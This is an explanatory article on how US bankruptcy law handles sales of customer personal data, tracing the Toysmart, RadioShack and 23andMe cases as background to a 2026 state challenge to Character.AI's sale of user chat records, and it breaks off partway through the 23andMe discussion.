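# Selling customer data in bankruptcy: Character.AI's chats compared with RadioShack and 23andMe

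## How US law lets a bankrupt company sell customer data

US law allows most sales of customers' personal information by bankrupt companies, on conditions that Congress enacted in 2005 after a dispute over a toy shop's customer list. In November 2026, 42 state attorneys general asked a Delaware bankruptcy court to stop Character.AI from selling the records of its users' long conversations with AI characters along with its platform.

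### Customer data as an asset

A company that files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code keeps operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under a court's supervision. Its property, including customer records, forms a legal pool called the estate, and its managers must try to get as much from the estate as they can for creditors. *Privacy During Bankruptcy Proceedings*, a guide by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, states that the debtor (the bankrupt company) may use, sell or lease the estate's property, customer data included, unless its own privacy policy prohibits the transfer.

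A customer list can be one of the more valuable assets a failed retailer has left, because a competitor who buys it saves the cost of finding those customers, which can be high. *Privacy for Sale* (2023), by the law professor Christopher Bradley, cites press figures that the toy shop Toysmart was spending nearly $200 to win each customer by the end of 1999, while each customer spent $44.

Insolvency also weakens a company's incentives to keep its promises about customer data. A healthy firm that breaks these promises may lose customers and face an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. Those risks matter less to a firm about to close, because it has no future business to protect and no money to pay a judgment. Bradley's companion article, *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* (2023), adds the practical concern that the IT staff who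 know where the data is stored and what the company promised about it are often the first to leave.

### From petition to closing

A debtor can quickly turn assets into cash through a sale under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets it sell property outside the ordinary course of its business if the court approves. The debtor first lists what it owns in schedules that have a line for customer lists, and it must state whether it keeps personally identifiable information and has a privacy policy about it. It then asks the court to approve a sale and a set of bidding rules. Often it has already found a buyer, called the stalking horse bidder, whose signed offer sets the minimum bid at the auction and who usually collects a fee if someone else wins. After the auction, the judge holds a hearing, listens to objections, and approves or refuses the winning bid. An approved sale usually closes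 soon afterward.

As Bradley points out, the parties have often negotiated the terms long before the company files for bankruptcy. The process may therefore be nearly over by the time it reaches court. Anyone who comes to the hearing with privacy concerns faces a signed contract, a waiting buyer and a debtor running out of cash.

Buyers like these sales because the court can let them take the assets "free and clear", meaning without the old company's debts and most claims against it. The old company's lenders have a claim on the sale price instead. Someone who bought the company's shares would get its unpaid bills and pending lawsuits too, but the buyer at a section 363 sale avoids nearly all of them. A customer who says the old company broke its promises has a claim against the bankruptcy estate, which may pay little or nothing. The buyer must obey the law in its own handling of the data,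 but it is not necessarily bound by the old company's promises. The surest way to bind it is to write those promises into the sale order, so most disputes in these cases are about the conditions of the sale.

### Toysmart, 2000 to 2001

Toysmart.com sold educational toys online from Waltham, Massachusetts. Disney took a majority stake in August 1999, and the next month Toysmart posted a privacy policy that promised registered users "your information will never be shared with a third party". Parents gave the company names, addresses, billing details and shopping preferences, and filled in family profiles with their children's names and birthdates.

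Toysmart closed its shop in May 2000. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2000), it immediately began soliciting bids for its assets, together or separately, and offered its customer lists on either an exclusive or a non-exclusive basis. On a non-exclusive basis, it could have sold the same list to several buyers. Press reports said the lists covered about 190,000 customers. Creditors forced the company into bankruptcy on 9 June.

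The FTC sued Toysmart on 10 July. The United States had no general privacy statute, and still has none, so the agency relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It argued that Toysmart's "never" was false because the company was now offering its customer lists for sale.

Less than two weeks later the two sides settled. Under the terms the FTC announced, Toysmart could sell the list only together with the whole website, and only to a "qualified buyer", meaning a company in a related market that agreed to succeed Toysmart as holder of the information and to follow its privacy policy. The buyer would need each customer's active consent to use the old data in a new way. If the court approved neither such a sale nor a reorganisation plan within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the list.

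The argument for allowing a sale to a qualified buyer is that a company that takes over the whole business is more a new owner than a "third party". If Disney had sold its shares in Toysmart to another toy company, Toysmart would have kept its customer list and nobody would have called that a breach. Customers are in much the same position when a buyer carries on the same business under the same promises. The argument has some force, but it depends on a reading of "third party" that a lawyer might use and that a parent probably wouldn't share.

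The five commissioners split three to two. Sheila Anthony, dissenting, doubted that a buyer's similarity to Toysmart could replace asking the customers. Swindle, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* (2000), wrote that "'never' really means never", although a footnote shows that he would have accepted the same sale if the customers had consented. Mozelle Thompson voted in favour but urged any buyer to give people notice and a chance to opt out.

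The states went further. Attorneys general from at least 44 of them (the title of their objection gives Massachusetts and 46 others) told the bankruptcy court that Toysmart should be allowed to sell only the records of customers who opted in. Judge Carol Kenner let the auction go ahead but declined to rule on the settlement, saying she would consider the question when there was a bidder.

Toysmart found no acceptable bidder for the list. "No one wanted to walk into a lawsuit," its lawyer said afterwards. In January 2001 Buena Vista Internet Group, a Disney subsidiary, agreed to pay the creditors $50,000, about 26 cents a customer, to have the list destroyed. Buena Vista owned 60% of Toysmart, according to Bronski, Chen and colleagues (2001) in *FTC vs. Toysmart*. Toysmart had also received a preliminary proposal of $100,000 but did not pursue it because it reckoned the objections would cost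 too much to overcome. Disney was buying "an end to a publicity firestorm", according to InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case* (2001). The court approved the destruction, so no judge decided whether the FTC or the states were right about the law.

### The 2005 amendments

Congress was already revising the Bankruptcy Code when the Toysmart story broke. Another failed web retailer, Living.com, had settled a similar dispute with the Texas attorney general. Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch proposed an amendment in response to such cases. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, a professional association, that amendment led to sections 231 and 232 of the 2005 bankruptcy act. The act defined personally identifiable information, restricted its sale under section 363, and created the office of consumer privacy ombudsman.

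The restriction in section 363(b)(1) protects only the information defined in section 101(41A). That definition covers a person's name, home address, email address, home telephone number, Social Security number or credit card number, if the person gave it to the debtor to get a product or service for personal, family or household use. If one of those items is present, the definition also covers a birth date and anything else that, in the wording the American Bankruptcy Institute quotes, "will result in contacting or identifying such individual physically or electronically".

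Bradley reads the Bankruptcy Code's definition of "personally identifiable information" as excluding data that the debtor bought from a broker and details that someone gave only to receive marketing. On this reading, it also excludes usernames, IP addresses, location records and browsing histories that aren't linked to a name or an address. The definition fits a mailing list very well, but it is less obvious that it fits a chat history.

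If the information qualifies, section 363(b)(1) places special restrictions on its sale only when two conditions are met. The debtor must have told individuals, in connection with offering a product or service, that it would not transfer their information to unaffiliated parties, and that policy must have been in effect on the day the bankruptcy case began. Otherwise, the sale goes forward like any other.

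The date matters because a company could replace a strict policy with a loose one just before filing. On a literal reading, the loose policy would govern even data collected under the strict one. Outside bankruptcy, however, the FTC has treated retroactive changes of this kind as unfair or deceptive, and some ombudsmen have followed the FTC. In the 2009 General Motors case, the ombudsman looked to the company's earlier policies because GM had only recently added a clause permitting the transfer. Bradley thinks that looking to earlier policies is the minority position.

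Even if the policy prohibits transfers, the debtor may still sell customer data if the particular sale is consistent with the policy. For example, a policy may say that the company never sells customer information and then, some paragraphs later, make an exception for a merger, a bankruptcy or a sale of the business. Lawyers call this exception a business continuity clause. Amazon revised its privacy policy within two weeks of Judge Kenner's refusal to approve the Toysmart settlement, apparently in response, and other companies followed. In 2015 *The New York Times* looked at 99 websites with English-language terms or privacy policies and found that 85 reserved the right to transfer users' information in such a transaction.

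If the sale would breach the policy, the debtor needs an ombudsman, a hearing and the judge's approval. The judge must give "due consideration to the facts, circumstances, and conditions" of the sale and must find that "no showing was made" that the sale would violate other applicable law. This wording appears to leave it to an objector to show that the sale is unlawful, and the debtor does not have to prove that it is lawful. If nobody comes forward, the judge can make the finding by default. *Data Sales Under Section 363* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Jimerson Birr, rightly stresses that these requirements are not a categorical ban.

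Under section 332, when the court orders an ombudsman, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appoints one disinterested person at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman may speak at the hearing and must give the court information about the sale. According to the text on FindLaw, this may include the debtor's privacy policy, how much privacy consumers might lose or gain, what the sale could cost or save them, and alternatives that would reduce the harm. The ombudsman must keep any personal information they learn confidential, and the estate pays for their work. Section 332 does not require the ombudsman to represent consumers' interests, although section 333 requires a separate ombudsman for hospital patients to represent the patients' interests.

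A debtor can also avoid this procedure by selling the data under a Chapter 11 plan, the document creditors vote on at the end of a case, because section 363(b)(1) does not apply to plans. Bradley found no case in which an ombudsman reviewed such a sale, and names the casino company Caesars as one that transferred the information of millions of customers without an ombudsman's review. A judge may still reject a plan if its proponents rely on means forbidden by law, but someone has to raise the objection, and customers seldom know that there is a plan.

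### Toysmart's promise under the 2005 test

The restriction would have applied to Toysmart. The company had closed, so selling its assets was outside the ordinary course of business. The names, addresses and card numbers that parents entered to buy toys clearly meet the definition, as does a child's birthdate when it is listed with a name. Data from visitors who registered but never ordered anything is a doubtful case, because they may not have been obtaining a product or service. The policy, which prohibited transfers to third parties, had been on the website since September 1999 and was still there when the creditors filed their petition on 9 June 2000.

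On Swindle's reading, the sale was plainly inconsistent with the policy. The debtor would answer with the FTC's idea that a successor to the whole business is not a third party, which some ombudsmen have since accepted. A judge who agreed could approve a sale to another toy company without an ombudsman's advice. Selling the list alone to the highest bidder would violate the policy on either reading.

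More likely, the US Trustee would appoint an ombudsman, who would probably recommend the FTC's qualified-buyer terms along with notice and a right to opt out. The states would then argue that a sale without opt-in consent breaks their consumer protection laws, and the FTC would say that its conditions were enough. Section 363(b)(1) does not specify whose view of "applicable nonbankruptcy law" should prevail. The judge would therefore face the dispute that Judge Kenner put off, but with an ombudsman's advice and, it seems, with the burden on the states.

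Bradley expects that a case like Toysmart's today would end in restrictions very similar to the FTC's. Those restrictions would give much less protection than Leahy described to the Senate when he said that once a company promised to keep children's information confidential, it would stay confidential. If Toysmart had added a business continuity clause to its policy before 9 June, a court taking a literal approach might have approved the sale of the business, including its customer list, without an ombudsman.

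### How often an ombudsman changes the deal

Bradley's two articles are the only comprehensive study of how the system works. The research team searched bankruptcy dockets from 2005 to July 2020 and found 141 cases in which an ombudsman filed a written report on a proposed sale of consumer data. About 60% of the debtors were retailers. Ombudsmen stated or implied that their work had changed the planned sale in only eight cases (5.67%), and Bradley adds that even those changes may have been small.

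That figure counts only changes that ombudsmen mentioned, and most of them wrote nothing either way about their own influence. It also misses deals that lawyers shaped in advance. In 119 cases (84.4%) the ombudsman applied qualified-buyer terms taken from Toysmart, which Baxter, in *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019), describes as still the template for sales that breach a privacy policy. Lawyers who know what an ombudsman will ask for can put it in the first draft, and in a significant number of cases the buyer already met the terms when the ombudsman arrived. Bradley says the study cannot establish whether ombudsmen caused changes. One would expect a low count of visible changes whether lawyers were anticipating the ombudsmen's terms or the system was hardly working.

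The rest of the evidence inclines Bradley toward the harsher view that the process is what the paper's title calls "privacy theater", a show of oversight with little behind it. The median ombudsman spent about 30 hours on a case, for a fee of just under $14,000. In 28 cases, the ombudsman filed the first report less than a week after being appointed. Four people handled nearly half of all the cases, and they freely reused their own text. Two reports by the same ombudsman, one on a restaurant chain and the other on a bicycle company, contained nearly identical legal analysis despite being written almost seven years apart. Bradley notes that such reuse is ordinary practice among lawyers and not a sign of bad work, but it does suggest that the analysis seldom depends on the particular data involved.

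The protections that ombudsmen recommend are also weaker than they appear. At least 96 reports recommended notifying customers, usually with a chance to opt out, but few people do. In the four cases for which Bradley could find numbers, between 0.5% and 1.8% of those notified opted out; at Loot Crate, a subscription-box company, that was 29,068 people out of 5.3 million. A bigger concern is that a buyer who has promised to follow the old privacy policy may later want to rewrite it, and 73 of the 141 reports did not address future changes. Ombudsmen rarely proposed destroying the data, even though that was the outcome in Toysmart.

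The cases above all had an ombudsman. A separate docket search found 80 results in which court papers included a statement, often boilerplate, that the case did not need one. Some debtors pointed to a business continuity clause, and others required every bidder to adopt the existing privacy policy. In the searches, these efforts to avoid an ombudsman nearly always succeeded. The dockets don't show how many of those 80 companies transferred customer data, so the number reflects a habit among lawyers and doesn't measure how much data is transferred without review.

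### What the US Trustee and the states can do

Besides appointing the ombudsman, the US Trustee has the right under the Code to be heard on any issue in a case, which includes objecting to a sale or to the ombudsman's fees. In the 2017 bankruptcy of Ignite Restaurant Group, the US Trustee complained that the proposed bidding rules did not address privacy. In response, Ignite offered terms that would hold any buyer to the company's existing privacy policies and require customers' express consent for additional uses of their data. This seems to have satisfied the court, and no ombudsman appears in the record. But US Trustees' offices have many other duties, and they may overlook a customer list that a sale motion includes under "general intangibles".

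State attorneys general can also appear and object. They are well placed to make the "showing" that section 363(b)(1) leaves to others, because the state consumer protection and privacy laws they enforce count as applicable nonbankruptcy law. They can question the debtor's staff under oath, negotiate conditions with the debtor and the buyer, or ask for the data to be destroyed, as Texas did in 2014 in the Mulligan Mint bankruptcy. The judge may overrule them. Their leverage comes mostly from delay, since a buyer who expects months of litigation may pay less or walk away, and a debtor short of cash cannot wait.

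Bradley's impression is that the involvement of attorneys general shifts the balance "considerably" and leads to abandoned deals and destroyed data more often than an ombudsman's does. The articles give examples but no rate, and attorneys general presumably choose the cases in which they have the best chance of success. They take part in few cases, and Bradley writes that they are unlikely to join many more because they have few lawyers to spare for bankruptcy dockets.

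## RadioShack, 2015: the states narrow the sale of a customer list

RadioShack's bankruptcy was one of the few that many state attorneys general joined. The electronics chain filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 5 February 2015, with decades of customer records among its assets. The case went to Judge Brendan Shannon, who now presides over Character.AI's bankruptcy.

### What RadioShack had collected and promised

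RadioShack collected customers' details at its tills, on its website and through franchised dealers. *You Are Selling My What?* (Van Aalten, Victor and Whinery, 2015) describes three databases. One held names, postal addresses and telephone numbers, another held email addresses, and the third held transactions. RadioShack's *Notice of Agreement Regarding Sale of Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2015), the court filing containing the eventual settlement, lists about 117 million customer records and more than 170 categories of data in total. Van Aalten and colleagues count 117 fields in the transaction database alone.

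Carlton Fields' *RadioShack's Consumer Data* treats each of the 117 million records as a separate consumer, which would be 37% of the US population. That is probably too many, because the records included business customers and, as the FTC noted, RadioShack had warned that many entries might be duplicates or out of date.

RadioShack had not kept the Social Security numbers it collected when people signed up for mobile phone contracts. It normally kept purchase records for three years unless the customer had bought a warranty or service plan, but for the previous five years it had kept all of them because lawsuits required it to preserve evidence.

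Signs in RadioShack's shops read, "We pride ourselves on not selling our private mailing list." Since at least April 2004, the company had also promised on its website that it would "not sell or rent your personally identifiable information to anyone at any time". As the law firm ZwillGen pointed out, the policy did not mention transfers in a merger or bankruptcy, which left the promise unqualified.

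### The objection led by Texas

RadioShack first offered its customer data in March 2015, through the sale adviser Hilco Streambank. Naked Security's *RadioShack to auction off customer data, violating own privacy policy* (2015) reported that the offer covered more than 65 million names and postal addresses and 13 million email addresses. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton objected the same month, calling the proposed sale a breach of RadioShack's policies and "a clear violation of Texas law".

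The states' legal argument relied on section 363(b)(1), which bars a sale that breaches a privacy policy if the sale is shown to violate other law. Every state prohibits deceptive statements to consumers, and the states argued that a company breaks those laws if it promises never to sell its list and then sells it. According to FBT Gibbons' *Why Does Radio Shack Ask for Your Phone Number*, Texas and Tennessee also specifically prohibit companies from selling personal information in ways that violate their own privacy policies. In those two states, breaching the policy would presumably have been enough to make the sale illegal, whether or not customers had been misled.

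Texas, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Tennessee objected formally, and more than thirty other attorneys general wrote letters of support, according to Hogan Lovells' *State AGs Demand Changes to Bankrupt Radio Shack's Use of Customer Data*. The coalition eventually had 38 members, including the District of Columbia. Writing a letter takes an office much less time than appearing in court, which helps explain how so many could take part.

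RadioShack at first backed away from selling its customer data. In March it sold more than 1,700 of its stores to General Wireless, an affiliate of the hedge fund Standard General, and left the data out of the sale. Reuters' *Shoppers' personal info not part of RadioShack sale* (2015) reported that Elise Frejka, the consumer privacy ombudsman in the case, confirmed this in a letter to Shannon. Paxton urged the company to rule out any future sale of the data, according to KFYO's *RadioShack Tables Plans to Sell Customers' Private Data*.

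RadioShack did not do so. On 10 April it asked the court for permission to auction its brand, other intellectual property and about 67 million customer files with complete names and postal addresses. About 8.3 million of those files also had an email address, and RadioShack offered another 200,000 or so email addresses without postal addresses. A file could also contain a telephone number and 21 fields of transaction data. The settlement uses these figures, but Van Aalten and colleagues, citing the ombudsman's report, describe a smaller offer of 11.9 million postal addresses and 3.1 million email addresses, limited to customers from the previous 12 months.

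### Apple and AT&T claim some of the records

Apple and AT&T, two of RadioShack's suppliers, objected that some of the customer data was not RadioShack's to sell. Apple read its reseller agreement to mean that RadioShack had given up any legal interest in information about people who bought Apple products (Sheahan and Patterson, 2015, *FTC, State Regulators, and Apple Weigh in on RadioShack Customer Data Sale*). On that reading, the records were not property of the estate, and section 363 lets a debtor sell only what belongs to the estate. AT&T made a similar claim about its own customers' details (InfoLawGroup, 2015, *RadioShack Bankruptcy Case Highlights Value of Consumer Data*).

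Apple's argument went further than the states'. If Apple was right, RadioShack had no right to sell those records, and neither an ombudsman's advice nor a careful set of conditions could have changed that. Customers could not easily make the same argument, because they had given RadioShack their details in return for a promise about how it would use them and had no contract reserving ownership.

AT&T also had a commercial interest. General Wireless had agreed to let Sprint, an AT&T competitor, run counters in its stores, where a list of AT&T customers would have been useful. JD Supra reported that AT&T had already disputed the March sale and settled with RadioShack in April.

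RadioShack and its sale adviser replied that they could not remove these customers. The company's database did not record whether a person had come in for a phone contract or for batteries, according to Consumerist's *The RadioShack Bankruptcy Consumer Privacy Report Is Out* (2015). Even so, the final sale order required General Wireless to obey Apple's reseller agreement, and Shannon stated that RadioShack would ensure that AT&T customers' information was not sold. *RadioShack Gets OK For Data Sale Deal With Verizon, AT&T* (Salvatore, 2015) reported that Verizon's customers were protected too. It is unclear how RadioShack planned to identify these records after saying it could not separate them.

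### The FTC's letter and the ombudsman's report

On 16 May Jessica Rich, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to Frejka about the sale. She gave the bureau's view, which was not necessarily the commissioners'. She warned that selling the data would break RadioShack's "express promise" and could be a deceptive or unfair practice. But she accepted that a bankrupt company has a legitimate interest in raising money for its creditors, and proposed conditions modelled on the FTC's settlement with Toysmart.

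Rich wrote that the FTC bureau's concerns would be "greatly diminished" if the sale met those conditions, which again required a buyer in substantially the same lines of business. Rich reasoned that such a buyer has a reputation to protect with the same customers, while the highest bidder for a bare list may not have one. Alternatively, RadioShack could ask customers for consent before the transfer and delete the data of everyone who did not give it.

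Frejka found that the winning bidder, General Wireless, met these terms. It had owned the stores since the beginning of April and intended to keep selling electronics in them. These facts weaken the objection from Sheahan and Patterson, who doubted that the bidder could qualify because a hedge fund was "hardly in the same line of business as RadioShack".

In a report filed on the same day as Rich's letter, Frejka advised that section 5 of the FTC Act "would likely prohibit" the transfer because it contradicted what RadioShack had told its customers. State consumer protection laws raised much the same problem. Frejka nevertheless supported a sale on the terms the parties had by then negotiated, and considered individual consent unnecessary because the records were not sensitive and most of the information was available from public sources. Writing to every customer by post would have cost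 more than the estate could afford and would probably have brought few replies.

The Los Angeles Times column *The RadioShack bankruptcy shows you can't trust a company's privacy pledge* (2015) drew the harsher lesson that a merchant's "never" doesn't mean never. Frejka's reasoning is sound about harm, since few people would suffer because a new owner of RadioShack knew their address and that they had bought a cable. It is less convincing about the promise, because RadioShack had promised not to sell the list at all, and its signs made no exception for information a stranger could find elsewhere.

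### What the settlement allowed

RadioShack, General Wireless and the states negotiated the settlement with a mediator between 14 and 16 May, and Frejka took part. Rich's letter is dated 16 May, so it probably came too late to shape the terms by itself. The term sheet names 17 states as parties, although the Texas Attorney General announced the settlement on behalf of all 38.

| Data | Offered in April 2015 | Allowed after mediation |
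|---|---|---|
| Names and postal addresses | About 67 million | Up to 67 million |
| Email addresses | About 8.5 million | Only those active in the two years before the bankruptcy |
| Telephone numbers | Included | None |
| Transaction data | 21 fields | 7 fields, from the previous five years |

The seven remaining fields were the store number, the date and time, the product's code, description and price, the type of payment and the amount paid. Most of the 14 fields that the parties struck out were of little interest. They included the store's name, address and telephone number, which a buyer could look up from the store number, as well as the register number, the sales assistant's initials and several lines of tax and totals. The settlement cut two-thirds of the transaction fields, but General Wireless could still see what people had bought, where, when and how they paid. The removal of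 customers' telephone numbers and older email addresses mattered more than the cuts to the transaction fields.

People whose email addresses were for sale got the best protection. General Wireless had to email them before it received their data, tell them that it had bought RadioShack's operating assets, and give them seven days to opt out. If someone opted out, or the email bounced, RadioShack could not transfer that person's information and had to destroy it. RadioShack could keep any data it was holding as evidence for a lawsuit, but had to destroy it once the lawsuit no longer required it. RadioShack also had to certify to the court what it had and had not transferred.

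The terms were much looser for customers with no email address on file, who accounted for at least 58 million of the 67 million files. General Wireless could take those files without telling anyone. It had to offer these customers an opt-out only if it chose to send them something by post within two years of closing, and RadioShack's term sheet explicitly put it under no obligation to do so. The term sheet also did not require General Wireless to delete the file of someone who opted out by post. That person would "continue to be subject to" RadioShack's old privacy policy. General Wireless did have to destroy the records of people whose mail came back undelivered, and to provide an opt-out on the RadioShack website and by telephone.

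The strongest protection for these customers was the old privacy policy. General Wireless agreed to follow it and acknowledged that it prohibited any further sale or transfer to third parties. The Texas Attorney General made clear that this ban also covered Sprint. The company could make material changes to the policy only for customers who actively agreed to them. Bradley found that many ombudsmen's reports leave open whether a buyer needs such consent.

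Paxton announced that "the overwhelming bulk" of RadioShack's consumer data would be destroyed. That is a fair description of the data fields, since General Wireless could take only a dozen or so of more than 170, but it is misleading about the number of customers affected. General Wireless could still get up to 67 million of the 117 million customer records, or 57%, and RadioShack had excluded the other 50 million before the mediation began. The announcement detailed the limits on email addresses but did not mention postal addresses.

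### The auction and the judge's finding

By the time of the mediation, General Wireless had already won the auction. It had raised its bid from $15 million to $26.2 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Standard General Makes Top Offer for RadioShack Name, Customer Data*. The price covered both the brand and the customer data. Hilco Global, the sale adviser's parent company, later called the data "a key element" of the package, but the parties published no separate figure for it. Even if the whole price were assigned to the data, it would come to about 39 cents for each of the 67 million files.

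A rival bidder wanted to offer $30 million. On 20 May Shannon refused to reopen the auction, saying that he would not second-guess the decision to switch from open bidding to final sealed bids (Associated Press, 2015). Van Aalten and colleagues add that he was worried about the privacy settlement. Texas had told the court that the states would support a sale only to General Wireless, and Shannon could not be sure that another buyer would get approval for the data. He passed up nearly $4 million for RadioShack's creditors partly to keep the states' agreement intact, which shows how much bargaining power the states had.

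Shannon had said before the auction that he would not approve the sale of any customer data that could not legally be sold, according to PhoneArena's *Apple and AT&T tell the bankruptcy court not to allow Radio Shack*. His order of 4 June found that "no showing was made" that the sale, on the agreed terms, would violate other law. The states had settled, and the term sheet obliged them to support the deal, so nobody was left to make that showing. The legal question the states had raised therefore went undecided, as it had with Toysmart.

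The parties agreed that the order should cite the test Congress enacted in 2005 and not mention the Toysmart precedent. The term sheet gives no reason for the omission. The states had opposed the FTC's Toysmart terms in 2000 because they wanted opt-in consent, and they may not have wanted a Delaware court to treat those terms as the standard.

### Why the states got most of what they wanted

The states won limits on the data, a buyer who had to keep RadioShack's old promises, and control over any future sale. They did not stop the sale or secure customers' consent before the transfer. The Rhode Island Attorney General's *Attorney General Kilmartin Announces Agreement to Protect Consumer Privacy* called the result "a road map for future bankruptcy proceedings".

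General Wireless accepted these concessions partly because it needed the RadioShack name more than the list. It had already bought the stores, and this purchase gave it the right to run them under the brand, as General Wireless Operations' *General Wireless Acquires the RadioShack Brand* explained. A long dispute over old email addresses would have put that right at risk. General Wireless also gave up little. RadioShack had been marketing only to customers who had shopped there in the past year, so a two-year limit on email addresses left General Wireless with every address RadioShack was still using.

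The form of the data also made the sale easier to narrow. RadioShack kept its records in columns with names like "SKU description" and "tender type", so lawyers on all sides could decide which columns to delete. A date limit was also easy to apply. Nobody had to read a customer's record to know what kind of information was in it, and anyone could check afterwards whether a forbidden column was still there. But this method works only for distinctions that the company has recorded. RadioShack had no column showing which customers had come through AT&T, and it said it couldn't separate them from the rest.

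Finally, Frejka could recommend an opt-out because the records, which contained names, addresses and receipts, seemed unlikely to hurt anyone. Van Aalten and colleagues, advising bankruptcy lawyers after the case, expected regulators to resist harder when the information was more sensitive. They also recommended that companies remove promises never to sell customer data from their policies, or add an exception for bankruptcy. If companies took this advice, the states would have much weaker grounds for objecting to future sales.

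### The buyer's own bankruptcy

General Wireless put the RadioShack brand into a subsidiary, General Wireless IP Holdings. Hilco Streambank's *The Exclusive Auction Includes 32,000 Unique Addresses in /24-/20 Subnets* (2017) lists the customer databases among the assets that also went there. The settlement had allowed a transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary. In June 2015 the subsidiary arranged to borrow up to $23 million from Kensington Technology Holdings and pledged substantially all its assets as security, apparently including the customer list.

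On 8 March 2017 General Wireless itself filed for Chapter 11, but the subsidiary did not. Shannon presided again. According to General Wireless Operations' *First Amended Disclosure Statement for the First Amended Joint Plan of Reorganization* (2017), the parent put its ownership of the subsidiary up for sale in June and received only Kensington's bid. Kensington paid by cancelling $15 million of the debt it was owed, and the sale closed on 1 August.

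The disclosure statement describes the subsidiary's assets as "intellectual property and related assets" and does not mention customer records in its account of the sale. If the subsidiary still had the list, Kensington gained control of it without any records being transferred, because the same company held the data before and after. A promise not to transfer information to third parties does little to prevent that. Section 363(b)(1) probably didn't apply either, since the bankrupt company was selling its ownership of the subsidiary, not the personal information itself. The subsidiary should still have had to follow RadioShack's old policy, but the duty to offer an opt-out in postal mailings lasted only two years from closing and ended at about the time Kensington was buying the company.

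## 23andMe, 2025: the states argue that genetic data cannot be sold without consent

The RadioShack settlement let the buyer take most customers' records without asking them. Ten years later, when the genetic testing company 23andMe offered its customers' DNA data for sale, 27 states and the District of Columbia argued that the company needed each customer's consent. Unlike the Toysmart and RadioShack disputes, this one ended with a judge's reasoned decision on whether state privacy law could stop the sale.

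23andMe filed for Chapter 11 on 23 March 2025 in the Eastern District of Missouri, where the case went to Judge Brian Walsh in St Louis.

### What 23andMe held and what it had promised

23andMe's customers sent it saliva samples, and it analysed their DNA to tell them about their ancestry and their risk of certain diseases. It had tested more than 15 million people by the time it filed for bankruptcy, according to *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025), which the state attorneys general submitted jointly. It linked each person's genetic data to their name, birth date and contact details. Customers could add a family tree, answers to health surveys and medical records, and about 10.4 million had agreed to let the company store their saliva. In 2023, hackers obtained about 7 million customers' personal data, and the legal claims that followed were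 perhaps the biggest strain on the company's finances.

23andMe's customers cannot change their genomes the way a RadioShack customer could change an email address. DNA also carries information about relatives who never bought a test. The states added that it could help identify descendants not yet born.

Unlike Toysmart and RadioShack, 23andMe had a business continuity clause. According to Walsh's *Memorandum Opinion* for the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, every version of the company's privacy statement since 2007 had warned that it might sell personal information as part of a merger, acquisition or asset sale. On 8 June 2022 the company added "bankruptcy" to that list and removed a promise not to sell, lease or rent individual customers' information to third parties "for research purposes" without their explicit consent.

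23andMe's advertising was much more reassuring than its privacy statement. The main privacy page opened with "Your privacy comes first" in large type. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson pointed out in a letter that 23andMe told users they controlled their data and could delete it at any time.

### How the case got an ombudsman

23andMe first told the court that it would not seek a consumer privacy ombudsman. White and Williams' *Data for Sale* notes that this position had a legal basis, since 23andMe's policy permitted the sale. The US Trustee asked for an ombudsman anyway. In April the company offered, as a compromise, to appoint a "customer data representative" to assess how it handled the data in the sale, but maintained that the law did not require an ombudsman (Herchenroeder and Thompson (2025), in *23andMe to Appoint Data 'Representative' in Bankruptcy Sale*).

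State and federal officials preferred someone the company had not hired. 23andMe agreed to an ombudsman after the states raised their concerns at a hearing on 29 April, according to *Attorney General Ellison issues updated consumer alert about 23andMe bankruptcy, data deletion* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025). A week later the US Trustee appointed Neil Richards, a professor of privacy law at Washington University in St Louis.

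Without that pressure, 23andMe might have sold its data without an independent review. Walsh knew of only one earlier section 363 sale of genetic data, by the testing company Invitae in 2024. Nobody in that case objected on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman.

### The auction

The auction began on 14 May with seven bidders and an opening bid of $52 million. After three days, the drug company Regeneron won with a bid of $256 million. The backup bidder, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a new nonprofit whose initials stand for "twenty-three and me". Anne Wojcicki, who co-founded 23andMe and ran it until the bankruptcy, had created TTAM to buy the company's assets. She and her affiliates supplied all its money. She had also tried to take 23andMe private before it filed for bankruptcy.

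TTAM made a new offer of $305 million after the auction. Shannon had refused to reopen RadioShack's auction for a higher bid, but Walsh allowed a final round on 13 June, with TTAM's offer as the starting bid. Regeneron did not bid higher.

TTAM's price works out to about $23 for each of the 13 million remaining customers, compared with at most 39 cents a file for RadioShack's list. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because TTAM also bought a working business, including its staff and laboratory services.

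### The states' property and consent theory

Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia sued 23andMe in the bankruptcy court on 9 June, when Regeneron was still the winning bidder. Their complaint, filed with the State attorneys general's *Adversary Proceeding Cover Sheet* (2025), asked Judge Walsh to declare what rights the company had in its customers' genetic material and data, and whether it could sell them without "express and informed consent".

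The states started from the settled rule that a bankruptcy estate gets only the property the debtor had, with whatever limits state law placed on it, and that section 363 does not enlarge those rights. Apple had used the same rule against RadioShack, relying on a contract to limit what could be sold. 23andMe's customers had no such contract, so the states needed another source for the limit.

The states relied first on the common law, which judges have developed case by case. They argued in their complaint that people have "inherent common law rights of ownership or control" over their saliva, their genetic code and the personal information attached to it. They offered little support for this. They conceded in a footnote that courts are "still grappling" with how to describe such rights, and they cited a California case in which a man had an interest "in the nature of ownership" in his stored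 semen. That interest is very different from a property right in a name and a birth date. If customers had such a right in their contact details, companies could hardly sell a mailing list without consent, and the states' own settlement with RadioShack would be hard to defend.

The states' statutory argument was much stronger. Texas, Arizona and Minnesota, among others, require a consumer genetic testing company to get a customer's separate express consent before it transfers their genetic data to anyone except its vendors and service providers. Ticking a box at sign-up does not count. Florida makes some transfers without consent a felony. Arizona also bars a company from relying on consent a customer gave while alive to transfer their test results after they die.

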